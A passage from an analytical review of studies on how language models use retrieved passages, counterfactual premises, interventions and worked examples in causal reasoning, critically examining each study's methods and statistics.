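The knowledge graph produced nearly the same score for every type of false sentence. It raised the score by 0.13 for swaps and 0.09 for exchanged effects, but by only 0.01 for shuffles. If about four in ten passages had no clear use, the gain from the useful ones was probably larger than these averages.

### Back-translation as a test of copying

A model given the original passage can answer by comparing strings. If the passage contains "methanol poisoning can cause blindness" and the sentence reverses the two names, the model can reject the sentence without knowing what "cause" means. Back-translation is meant to make this harder, so a model should lose most of its advantage if it relies on exact wording but keep it if it relies on meaning.

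GPT-4's score fell by 0.11 for both swaps and shuffles, but it kept about 70% of its gain over having no help for swaps and about half for shuffles. It therefore didn't depend entirely on exact wording. However, a model could also have kept much of the gain through looser copying, by matching only the disease names and their order, because translation often leaves the names unchanged and may preserve their order.

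The drop of 0.11 is also weak evidence of copying. Translation introduces mistakes, and a mistake in a disease name or in the phrase that links two diseases can remove the information the model needs. Rewording alone can also lower scores. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost between 6 and 10 percentage points of accuracy when the experimenters reworded multiple-choice questions. On the assumptions above, a fall of 0.11 in MCC is between 5 and 6 points of accuracy, so it is no bigger than the effect of rewording in a test with no passage to copy from. (The two small models may have remembered some of the original questions, in which case part of their loss came from recall.)

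For exchanged effects, back-translation raised the score from 0.37 to 0.50. Copying would not explain this increase, and neither would understanding, since a translated passage should contain no more information than the original. Perhaps the translation broke up long sentences and made the pairs easier to tell apart, or the increase may be due to chance. Averaged over the three types of false sentence, GPT-4 scored about the same with the original passage (0.58) as with the back-translated one (0.55).

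A stricter test is to leave the passage in a foreign language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested models this way on questions whose answers appear in a passage. A passage in any of the languages made the models much more accurate than no passage, although one in the language of the question helped most. Accuracy had no significant link with how many word fragments the languages shared, so the gains would be hard to explain by string matching. However, a model could find a stated answer by translating the passage and looking it up, without any causal reasoning.

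Changing the order of cause and effect would distinguish between the explanations better than back-translation does. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) describes how researchers rewrote texts, some of them medical, once with the cause first and once with the effect first. Some models did much worse when the effect came first, especially when no word such as "because" marked the relation.

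The same edit would work on Zhang and colleagues' passages. Suppose the passage says "Blindness can result from methanol poisoning." Then "Methanol poisoning can cause blindness" is true but reverses the order of the names, while "Blindness can cause methanol poisoning" is false but keeps it. A model that matches names in order would get both wrong, so the edit would distinguish it from a model that interprets the passage correctly.

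### False to the passage but true in medicine

Moving the entities in a true sentence doesn't always make it false. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of exchanged effects links methanol poisoning to diarrhoea. They count the altered sentence as false, but the US National Library of Medicine's MedlinePlus page *Methanol poisoning* lists diarrhoea as a symptom, so half of the sentence is true. Exchanges are particularly likely to cause this problem because many diseases share symptoms. Swaps can cause it too when each condition can lead to the other, as with insomnia and anxiety.

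Even a few such sentences limit the score a well-informed model can get. Suppose a test has 50 true sentences and 50 altered ones, and 10 of the altered ones happen to be true. A doctor who judged every sentence correctly would disagree with the answer key on those 10 and get an MCC of 0.82.

The layers therefore also test different things. A model with no help can only judge whether a sentence is medically true, while a model given the original passage can judge whether the sentence agrees with it, which is much closer to what the answer key records. Some of the gain from the passage could therefore come from learning which standard to apply. The knowledge graph might even lower the model's score. If the graph lists diarrhoea under methanol poisoning and the model accepts the claim for that reason, it has used the evidence properly but agrees less with the answer key.

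Another weakness of the scoring is that Zhang and colleagues dropped answers that were not clearly yes or no. A model that gets 60 of 100 sentences right, gets 20 wrong and answers 20 unclearly has an accuracy of 75% if the unclear answers are dropped and 60% if they count as wrong. If the model gives unclear answers more often in one layer than in another, the two layers' scores also cover different sentences.

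They report no margins of error either, and they treat some very small differences as drops. With 500 answers, half of them to true sentences, an MCC of about 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.04. On a test of that size, the change from 0.39 to 0.37 for exchanged effects could easily be due to chance. The gain from 0.33 to 0.71 for swaps is much too large for chance to explain.

### Causality as part of the meaning of a sentence

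Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models can detect the entities involved in causality and recognise direct causal relations, but have no specialised cognition for causality. They think models merely treat causality as part of a sentence's "global semantic", or overall meaning.

GPT-4's scores without help give this some support. The hardest alteration to detect was swapping cause and effect, which changes the gist of a sentence least, and the easiest was shuffling, which disrupts a sentence most. But a model that used ordinary causal knowledge might show the same pattern, since a shuffled sentence can contain several absurd claims and the model has to detect only one.

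The scores with the original passage fit the conclusion less well. Swaps were the easiest to detect, but they should have been hard if GPT-4 had compared only the gist of the sentence with the gist of the passage, because a swap leaves the topic and the pairs the same. GPT-4 was evidently sensitive to direction, or at least to the order of the names.

These scores can't show whether models treat causality differently from other kinds of meaning, because every altered sentence was originally causal. To find out, an experimenter would need to make the same alterations to sentences about another relation, such as which organ contains which tissue. If a model responded to both sets in the same way, that would support the conclusion that it treats causality like other kinds of meaning. It still wouldn't show that the model understands causality badly, since people also read a sentence's causal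 claims as part of its meaning.

A more basic difficulty is that the task requires hardly any causal computation. The original passage and its back-translation state the relation in question, and a useful entry in the knowledge graph comes close to stating it. Without any of these, the model can rely on recall. It never has to work out the effect of an intervention or combine several causal links. The study therefore tests how models use a stated causal claim, but not whether they can derive one.

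Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller models, including some specialised ones, and BERT, a much older language model trained for the task on labelled sentences. That training makes BERT hard to compare with GPT-4, because BERT could have learned which words usually appear in the position of a cause and rejected a sentence with a symptom there, without any knowledge of the disease. A high score for BERT would show that the alterations leave traces a program can learn to detect. GPT-4's prompt contained no labelled sentences, so GPT-4 could not learn those traces from it.

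Another check used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and less predictable sentences have higher perplexity. A model might reject "Blindness can cause methanol poisoning" only because people rarely write such things. If altered sentences have higher perplexity than true ones, that difference may account for some of the score without help. Equal average perplexities would make this less likely, but wouldn't rule it out for particular sentences.

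The study's models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly with newer ones. The closest later work may be *CausalityCheck*, a tool that turns one causal dataset into several kinds of task. Its developers tested 18 models and found that the models still misidentified causal chains and relied on what the developers call empirical inference. This doesn't show whether today's models would depend on the wording of a passage as much as GPT-4 did.

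### G²-Reasoner

Chi and colleagues, who distinguish level-1 from level-2 reasoning, used retrieved text to make models reason better. Their method, G²-Reasoner, is named for general knowledge and goals. A program searches for facts related to a causal question and adds them to the prompt. The facts come from a collection of about 16 megabytes, built from the answers in a public set of general-knowledge questions. Because models tend to drift from their task as they write, a further instruction tells the model to focus on finding the correct causal relationship.

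Chi and colleagues justify the retrieval step with a formula. X is the cause in the question, Y is a possible effect, T is the text of the question, and C stands for general knowledge about how the world works. They say that the best answer is the Y with the highest value of

E[P(Y | X, T, C)], averaged over C,

and that this is the same as the Y with the highest P(Y | X, T). The law of total probability does connect the two expressions, but only if the average gives each possible C the weight P(C | X, T), which is how likely it is in light of the question. Chi and colleagues weight by the general distribution of C instead. The results can differ whenever the question is informative about C, as it should be in their causal graph, where C is a confounder. In any case, P(Y | X, T) doesn't contain C, so the formula doesn't explain why retrieving facts would help. They acknowledge that it would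 strictly require a complete knowledge base, and defend it as a useful guide.

The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. Chi and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions, comparing G²-Reasoner with direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CausalProbe-H, the harder of the two CausalProbe-2024 news sets they used.

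| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.3 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Retrieval alone | 57.5 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| G²-Reasoner | 58.2 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 69.6 |

G²-Reasoner beat direct answers for all four models here, by 1.2 points on average. Across all five sets, it did better than direct answers in 15 of 20 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. The largest gain for GPT-3.5 was 2.2 points, on the set in the table. That gain probably wasn't random, because the model's scores varied by only a few tenths of a point when Chi and colleagues repeated the test. In the repeated runs, Claude 3 Opus scored 70.1% with G²-Reasoner and 70.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which needs no retrieval.

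Chi and colleagues write in their abstract that G²-Reasoner "significantly enhances" causal reasoning, particularly in fresh and counterfactual contexts. But in their results they write that it "cannot significantly outperform the baselines", which they attribute to the small knowledge base and the limits of the search. The largest average gain, 1.9 points, was on COPA, a set of everyday causal questions that was already over a decade old, rather than on fresh material. Most of that gain came from Llama 2, whose score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%. The same model scored 81.2% with step-by-step reasoning and no retrieved facts.

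Retrieval alone did worse than direct answers in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the goal instruction is effective, which is plausible. However, they tested direct answers, retrieval alone, and retrieval with the instruction, but not the instruction alone, so their experiment can't show whether the retrieved facts contributed anything once the instruction was there. If the instruction alone would have done as well, the gains from combining the two are evidence about prompting and not about general knowledge.

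### Why researchers read the gains differently

Zhang and colleagues treat a gain from retrieved text as a sign that the model needed a shortcut, while Chi and colleagues treat it as a step towards genuine reasoning. They differ partly because Zhang and colleagues wanted to diagnose what models do without help and how they use help when given it, while Chi and colleagues wanted to build something that gives better answers. Bansal and Agarwal share Chi and colleagues' aim. Their survey arranges methods by how much structured context they supply, from plain prompts to retrieval based on causal graphs. This arrangement closely resembles Zhang and colleagues' layers, but the survey presents the added structure as a remedy for weak causal reasoning, not as a way to test it.

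Someone who only wants correct answers needn't care whether a model copies or reasons, but the difference matters for a claim about reasoning. Chi and colleagues' own definitions weaken their claim, because a model that repeats an answer from a retrieved passage is still at level 1, however much its score improves.

*Compressed Causal Reasoning* (Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan, 2025) is a clearer example of reading too much into a gain. The researchers compressed Llama-3-8B by storing its weights with less precision, and wanted to know whether retrieval could make up for any damage. They tested the model on CLadder, a benchmark with separate questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. They built the collection of "causal facts" by putting the words "Causal fact:" in front of each correct answer to the benchmark's questions. For every question, the program retrieved the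 three facts that seemed closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.

Accuracy on intervention questions rose from 51.4% to 53.1%, or 17 more correct answers out of 1,000. This small gain is more likely to reflect a leaked answer or a change in how often the model said "yes" than better causal reasoning. The answers in CLadder are "yes" and "no", so a fact made from one of them contains no causal structure, and even with correct answers in its prompt, the model was barely better than guessing. Nwaiwu and colleagues suggest that retrieval can selectively reinforce reasoning about interventions and partly offset the effects of compression, but there was no loss to offset, because the uncompressed model had scored 50.7% on the same kind of question.

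In *Structure Over Scale*, Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026) are more careful about what they credit for an improvement. They used a language model to build a graph of causes and effects from medical texts. When someone asks a question, a program finds the matching points in the graph, follows the arrows to possible outcomes and collects the passages attached to those arrows. The model that writes the answer sees the passages but not the graph. Using the graph added 6 percentage points over choosing passages by similarity of meaning alone. They credit this gain to the graph, which they describe as a filter for retrieval, and don't claim that the model reasons better. The result isn't evidence that it does, since the program follows the causal links before the model sees the question.

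Training can also improve a model. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on causal problems also improved on other benchmarks, including the easier of Chi and colleagues' two news sets. Retrieved text cannot explain that improvement, but the training could have taught the model surface cues that the benchmarks share.

A gain from retrieved text can be evidence of reasoning if the text supplies only premises and the model has to combine them, as with the separate steps from smoking to cancer. Chi and colleagues' general facts are probably closer to premises than to stated answers, which favours their interpretation. To support it, they would need to show that the retrieved facts didn't state the answers and that scores rose mainly on questions where the facts supplied a missing step.

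## Supplying premises that contradict what the model knows

In the layered retrieval study, the passages mostly agreed with medical knowledge, so a model could often get the right answer from either the passage or memory. When a premise contradicts what the model knows, the two sources lead to different answers. Suppose a prompt tells a model to assume that smoking prevents cancer, then asks whether it does. A model that relies on memory will answer no, and one that uses the premise will answer yes.

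That "yes" is not evidence of reasoning, because the model only has to repeat the premise. Liu, Yao and colleagues point out in *Untangle the KNOT* that earlier studies had examined how far models extract conflicting knowledge from a text, but not whether they can reason with it.

A harder question requires the model to combine a new premise from the prompt with a fact from memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still remember that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

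A model could get even this question right by repeating Italy, the only country mentioned in the premise. Two more of their questions, slightly reworded here, help to rule that out.

| Question | Recall | Repeating the premise | Combining the premise with stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Italy | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | French | Spain | Spanish |
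| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada | France |

The language question distinguishes all three routes because the word "Spanish" isn't in the prompt. The New York question tests whether the model uses a premise only where it is relevant.

*CRiT-QA* (2026), a set of multi-step questions, keeps each original question but replaces every reasoning step and its supporting evidence. The model has to connect several new facts and needs no stored ones. Gaps in its stored knowledge therefore can't cause wrong answers, but the test also can't show whether the model can select which stored facts to keep.

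### Four kinds of premise

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder applied the idea to cause and effect. They gave a model a premise and asked a yes/no question about whether one event causes another. The premise could reinforce what the model already knew, add something new, contradict it, or be irrelevant to the question. They tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning. The table gives their example of each condition and the approximate accuracy.

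| Condition | Premise | Question | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adding | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | 90% |
| Contradicting | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
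| Irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% | Higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning |

They give no count of the test questions, although their charts include 95% confidence intervals.

In the reinforcing and irrelevant examples, a model can ignore the premise and answer correctly from memory, so the high scores there show mainly that an extra sentence did not disrupt the models' answers. The other two conditions test whether a model uses the premise. Yamin and colleagues suggest that these two differ only in how strongly the premise conflicts with the model's existing beliefs. A model probably has a weak belief that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables, and a much stronger one that rain doesn't make deserts grow.

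Fine-tuning helped a lot when the premise added to the model's knowledge but very little when it contradicted that knowledge. This is surprising if the training taught the model to combine a causal link from the prompt with a stored one, because both conditions require that. The scores fit two other explanations. The model may have learned patterns specific to this kind of question, which is how the researchers explain the gain, or it may have learned to combine the links but still been unable to override strong prior knowledge.

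The researchers identify two ways a model can fail. In **context-ignoring**, the model answers from stored facts despite the premise. In **context-overfitting**, it follows the premise even where the premise has no bearing on the question. They describe the model's answers as oscillating between stored facts and the premise when the two conflict.

A model that only recalled familiar answers would score 0%, not 50%, if every contradicting question were like the cactus one, where the right answer is the opposite of the familiar one. An average can also hide the fact that a model always gives the same answer, as in the antibiotic problem. An experimenter should therefore report a separate score for questions where memory and the premise lead to different answers, and should also score questions whose right answer is yes separately from those whose right answer is no.

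### Whether to accept the premise

Rejecting a false premise may be reasonable. People who ask questions with mistakes in them often want to be corrected, and a model that accepted every retrieved passage would be easy to mislead. But a model's knowledge goes out of date. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar) examines conflicts caused by facts that changed after a model's training, and whether a fact's changeability can help resolve them. A passage that names a new prime minister is more likely to be right than one that puts Paris in Italy. Without instructions in the prompt on how to treat the premise, the test partly measures how readily the model accepts the source.

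Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder told models to accept the premise by beginning their prompts with "Assume that", so a model that rejected it was not following the request. The rest of the wording was less clear. The direct prompt asked whether, "given this statement", one event would "logically cause" another. A strict reader could take this to mean that the answer must follow from the statement alone. "Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables" doesn't by itself imply that rain improves his health, so "no" would be defensible. But the prompt then invited the model to extrapolate beyond the context, which suggests that the answer need not follow from the statement alone. The step-by-step prompt omitted that invitation, so comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning.

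The cactus example is flawed in a different way, because its premise undermines the stored link that the model is supposed to use. Cacti grow in deserts because deserts are dry, so they might not spread in a desert that grew because of heavy rain. A model might also say yes just because plants need water, and so be right without using the premise.

A clearer instruction would be: "For this question, treat the following statement as true, even if it is false in reality. Otherwise, use what you know about the world. Count indirect causes." The premise should also leave intact the stored link needed to answer the question. For example, the prompt could state that coffee makes people sleep deeply, and ask whether a cup at bedtime would leave most people rested the next morning. The answer from ordinary knowledge is no, but the premise and the stored link from deep sleep to feeling rested together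 give yes. Also asking whether the cup would leave most people tired reverses both answers, which helps detect a model that always answers yes.

It also helps to ask both questions without the premise. If the model's answers don't then indicate that coffee at bedtime leaves people tired, there is no conflict to test. If it gives the familiar answer about the real world and the opposite answer under the assumption, it can evidently distinguish the assumption from the real world.

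The experimenter could also ask for the intermediate step. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) notes that researchers still grade counterfactual reasoning largely by the final answer, although a response can sound plausible while drifting from the premise or adding unsupported causal links. A model that answers "yes, because coffee is relaxing" has reached the right answer without the required link.

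### Small models trained from scratch

Companies train their models to be factual, which may make the models less likely to accept false premises. To study the problem without that influence, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder trained small transformers on an invented world, a random graph of entities joined by relations, in which each entity and relation was a single token. They trained the models on every individual link and some two-link combinations until the models could work out combinations they had not seen.

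They then fine-tuned the models on questions that supplied one changed link and required combining two links. The questions were split equally among the three cases in the Paris table, where the changed link is the second one needed for the answer (Italy), the first (Spain), or irrelevant (New York).

The models quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave them high accuracy on questions like the Italy one, where that entity is always the answer. They never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the training questions. This failure is context-overfitting. The commercial models instead had the most trouble accepting a premise that contradicted their knowledge.

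Fine-tuning often makes a network forget what it learned earlier. To test whether this caused the failure, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on a task that changed only the format of the answer, with no false premises. Accuracy reached 100%, so the general forgetting that fine-tuning causes can't explain the failure. In another experiment, they mixed counterfactual questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards. Accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds, and it rose faster when a special token marked the counterfactual questions.

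The small models could therefore use a premise selectively, but had difficulty learning to do so late in training. They had no factuality training, so such training can't be necessary for a model to have trouble with false premises. It may still explain why the commercial models made the opposite mistake, as the researchers suggest, but they did not compare commercial models with and without it. The invented relations had no causal meaning, so the experiment tests how models combine stored and supplied facts in general.

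### Stories that reverse the usual order or the usual effects

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models on short stories, with every necessary causal link stated in the prompt. They started with a chain of causes, had a language model write a sentence for each link, and then asked the models being tested whether one event in the story had caused another. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024).)

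To test the effect of order, the researchers told the same kind of story forwards and backwards. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. In the backward version, the fundraiser comes first, followed by the wine tasting that made it possible and then the exhibition. Both versions have the same causal relations, so this is a test of invariance. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories of 4 to 20 events but much worse on backward ones, and the gap tended to widen as the stories got longer. It often treated the event mentioned first as the cause.

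One experiment tested the effect of stored knowledge with forward stories, which describe causes before their effects, in which familiar causes had the opposite of their usual effects. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which sharpens her thinking. The model is asked whether the stressful job leads to increased happiness. In the story it does, but no single sentence states this, so the model has to join two links. A model that relied on order would also answer yes, because the job comes first, so a preference for early causes can't explain GPT-4o's poor scores on these stories.

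They repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims taken from the web. To find conflicts with what the model knows, they asked it whether one event typically affects another and whether such an effect would be atypical. About 5% of the relations, such as a chain from streambank erosion to higher prices, contradicted its answers. They then collected 100 stories with a conflict and 100 without. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

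| Stories | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

In these conflicting pairs, the chain contains an effect that contradicts the model's stored knowledge, so the right answer should be yes. A model answering purely from recall would score about 0%, so GPT-4o's score of 52.1% means that it followed the story about half the time. Stored knowledge had a large influence on its answers, but GPT-4o was far from ignoring the text.

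The prompt in this experiment called the story hypothetical and asked for the answer "according to the hypothetical narrative", so the model could not have misread the request. The prompt for the invented stories was weaker, because it only told the model to use the story "as context". A careful reader might also doubt that some of the stories assembled from web sentences describe a single chain. In one story, higher prices generally reduce demand, and in the next sentence reduced demand leads to lower prices in the soybean and corn trade.

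For the last column of the table, GPT-4o arranged all the events in a story into a causal chain, and a program read the answer from the chain. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues conclude that building the chain makes the model attend to the whole story and avoid the shortcuts. In their invented stories, the benefit disappeared when they gave the model its chain along with a backward story and asked it to answer.

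However, the extraction prompt for the CauseNet stories also made the task easier. It listed the events and told the model to put all of them in a single chain, so the model only had to find the order and could not say that two events were unrelated. The direct question allowed it to answer "no". Some of the rise from 52.1% to 93.2% probably comes from this difference. In the human check, pairs of graduate students both rebuilt the exact chain for at least 97% of the stories they read, but they too had a list of events and knew that the answer was a chain. Nobody seems to have asked them the yes/no questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

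Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a few worked examples fixed the two problems. In tests on the invented stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on unfamiliar effects than the smaller Llama models, perhaps because they had learned more about the usual effects. GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, was about as accurate on backward stories as on forward ones, and did much better than the other models on unfamiliar effects. The researchers also see its occasional errors on forward stories as a sign of real reasoning, but its similar accuracy in both directions is better evidence, since errors have many causes.

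GPT-5 handled contradictory premises better here than in the four-condition test, where it did badly. One likely reason is that each story contains both links, whereas in the four-condition test the model had to supply one from memory and work out which learned facts the premise changed. That test's less clear wording may also have contributed.

### Interventions on familiar causes

An intervention can also make a familiar relation misleading. Altitude normally affects temperature, but not in a room where someone has set it with a thermostat. In the notation used earlier, do(temperature = x) removes every arrow into temperature. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described a small causal graph to models in words, told them that someone had intervened on one variable, and asked which causal relations remained.

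This is a good test for copying. If the prompt contains "altitude causes temperature" and the question is whether altitude changes temperature after an intervention on temperature, a model that matches the question to that sentence will wrongly answer yes. Kasetty and colleagues also asked the question without the intervention and gave credit only if the model got both right, so a model could not pass by always answering no.

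They named the variables in three ways. Some graphs used random letters. Others included a known cause and effect, such as altitude and temperature, from a collection called the Tübingen pairs. The rest mismatched variables from the same collection, as in "age causes temperature". They expected a model relying on memory to do worst on the known pairs, because it would still assert the relation after the intervention. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 15 for a graph with one arrow and an intervention on the effect.

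| Model | Random letters | Known pairs | Odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 14 | 11 |

The known pairs were not the hardest, and Kasetty and colleagues found no evidence that the GPT models relied purely on memorised relations. But each cell had only 15 questions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

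The lower scores on odd pairs might be a sign of recall. To get credit, a model had to accept that age causes temperature before the intervention, which contradicts its stored knowledge. Because the odd pairs conflict with memory before the intervention and the known pairs only after it, comparing their scores doesn't isolate how much memory interferes. The random letters are a better baseline.

Tests with random letters compared relations that the intervention removed with relations it left intact. A model that only read the arrows in the prompt would do well on the intact relations and badly on the removed ones. GPT-3.5 showed a significant gap in one case, scoring 47% on intact relations and 20% on removed ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo scored about the same on both. In a chain from A to B to C, GPT-4-turbo also recognised every time that an intervention on B stops A from affecting C, which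 requires more than noticing that someone has set the variable named in the question.

These results are much better than those for contradictory premises, even though the models are older. The prompts stated that they listed all the known causal relations, so a model had little need to use its own knowledge. An intervention also doesn't require a false premise, since altitude can affect temperature in general but not in a heated room.

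### Removing prior knowledge and adding irrelevant text

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) removed familiar knowledge instead of contradicting it. They compared more than 20 models with 48 students from an earlier psychology experiment. Each question described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. In some versions for the models, they replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings. In others, they inserted irrelevant text, either mock Latin filler or sentences from another story.

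The questions gave no base rates or causal strengths, so no single number was correct. The researchers looked instead for patterns that should appear whatever the numbers are. One is called explaining away. If a lawn is wet, it may have rained, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. With C₁ and C₂ as the causes and E as the effect, the size of this change is

P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 0) − P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 1).

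It was only about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. The other pattern is that learning about the sprinkler should not change the probability of rain if nobody has looked at the lawn. Most models' answers fit this pattern, but the students' answers often did not.

The researchers then asked whether a simple causal model could reproduce each participant's answers. In this model, each cause that is present produces the effect with probability m₁ or m₂, and unmentioned causes produce it with probability b:

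P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

The researchers fitted the formula to ten of the eleven questions and used it to predict the answer to the eleventh. The predictions were good for many models, especially after step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence that those models applied one consistent set of assumptions across questions. Recall would not explain that consistency where the names were random strings.

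The fitted values suggest that most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient, while the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. That could account for much of the difference in explaining away. If each cause is present half the time, either one always produces the effect, and nothing else does, explaining away is 0.5. If m₁, m₂ and b are all 0.4 instead, it is only 0.06, because a wet lawn is then weak evidence for either cause. A low figure is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Allowing for unmentioned causes doesn't excuse the students' other error, though, because they were told in the story that the causes were independent.

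Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust model, gave nearly the same pattern of answers with familiar names, random names and irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was much more sensitive to these changes when it answered directly, but step-by-step reasoning made it more consistent. Across the models, irrelevant text often weakened explaining away, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Irrelevant text also made more of the models treat the independent causes as related, though still less than the students did.

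The students saw only the original stories, so the experiment can't show whether people would handle random names and irrelevant text better or worse than models. The prompts also didn't specify whether to consider causes that the story left out, so the models and the students may have answered slightly different questions. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap between them. Adding a sentence that states whether anything else can produce the effect would remove the ambiguity.

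## Changing the worked examples

Retrieved passages and premises give a model facts about the case it is asked about. A worked example gives the solution to a different case, so it helps only if something in it carries over. Suppose the example is "The café raised its prices. Fewer customers came. Which event caused the other? The café raised its prices." It shows a format (the answer is a copied sentence), a label set (the answers to choose from) and a surface pattern (the cause comes first). If the example also explains why higher prices keep customers away, it may convey a causal method too. An experimenter can test for each of these with a different edit.

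| What the example may convey | Edit to the example | Sign that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Replace the sentences with filler but keep the layout | Most of the benefit remains |
| Label set | Keep the questions but choose their answers at random from the right set | Most of the benefit remains |
| Surface pattern | Reverse the order of the events, but not in the test question | Accuracy falls |
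| Causal method | Remove the explanation but keep the question and answer | The benefit for new kinds of case disappears |

### Examples in one order and the question in another

*Investigating causal understanding in LLMs* (Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler, 2022) was an early test of surface patterns on four sizes of GPT-3. One task gave the model two sentences, such as "My car got dirty" and "I washed the car", and asked which caused the other. To reduce the role of world knowledge, another task described chains in which one coloured ball hits another until the last one falls into a hole. A further version replaced the balls with nonsense words such as "schleep" and "blubb".

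Without examples, the largest model did much worse when the first two sentences were swapped, especially on the balls and nonsense words. With one or five examples in the same swapped order, it did nearly as well as before. The examples might have helped it attend to the content, or might only have shown it where in the text to find the answer.

To test whether a model copies the position of the answer from the worked examples, Hobbhahn and colleagues put the events in one order in the examples and in the other order in the test question. Suppose the example starts with the ball that began the chain. In the test question, the first sentence has the red ball hitting the green ball, and the second has the blue ball hitting the red one. The blue ball began the chain, but a model that copies the position will choose red.

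The largest model's accuracy fell by about 0.2, whether it was given one example or five. A model that relied only on position would have got almost everything wrong. If position determined some of the answers and content determined the rest, a fall of 0.2 means position determined about one answer in five. The effect seemed stronger for the everyday sentences than for the balls and nonsense words. That may be because the everyday sentences don't state which event caused which, so the text gave the model less information.

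When the examples were in reversed order and the question was in normal order, the model was less accurate with five examples than with one. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the extra examples "baited" the model into following the form, but this drop occurred in only one of the two mismatched conditions. A partly contrary result came from chains of five balls, where the model seemed to do better on the later balls when the orders differed. The researchers could not explain why. They ran no statistical tests and call their findings intuitive judgments, so the comparison between five examples and one is weak evidence. They also asked readers not to treat the results as a "gotcha", because they expected later models to solve such tasks by content. GPT-5's similar accuracy on forward and backward stories fits that expectation, although that experiment did not use mismatched examples to mislead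 the model.

### An experimental strategy learned from four games

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples can convey a method. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, a game with three objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. In each game, only one of these features earns a reward, and the player has to discover which.

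The player starts with three experiments. In each, the objects are identical until the player changes one feature of one object, which makes that object unique. The player chooses it and learns whether it earns a reward. In the final round the player can't change anything, and each object is unique in a different feature. The objects might be a purple solid ellipse, a green solid trapezoid and a green striped ellipse. If shape earned the reward in the experiments, the right choice is the trapezoid.

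The prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features, for example colour and shape, earned a reward. In the test game, the third feature, texture in this example, earned the reward. The model chose correctly far more often than chance when the examples included explanations of each result and step-by-step reasoning before the final choice. Without either, it had some success with the two familiar features but did not generalise to the new one. Explanations or reasoning alone also helped, but the results were more reliable with both.

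This is stronger evidence than repeating a pattern successfully, because here the pattern leads to the wrong answer. The example games did include experiments on texture, but these never earned a reward. A model that chose the kind of object that had won before would pick the one with the unique colour or shape and lose every time. To win, the model had to use the result of an experiment in the new game. The model also did much better than chance when the researchers added a fourth object to the final round.

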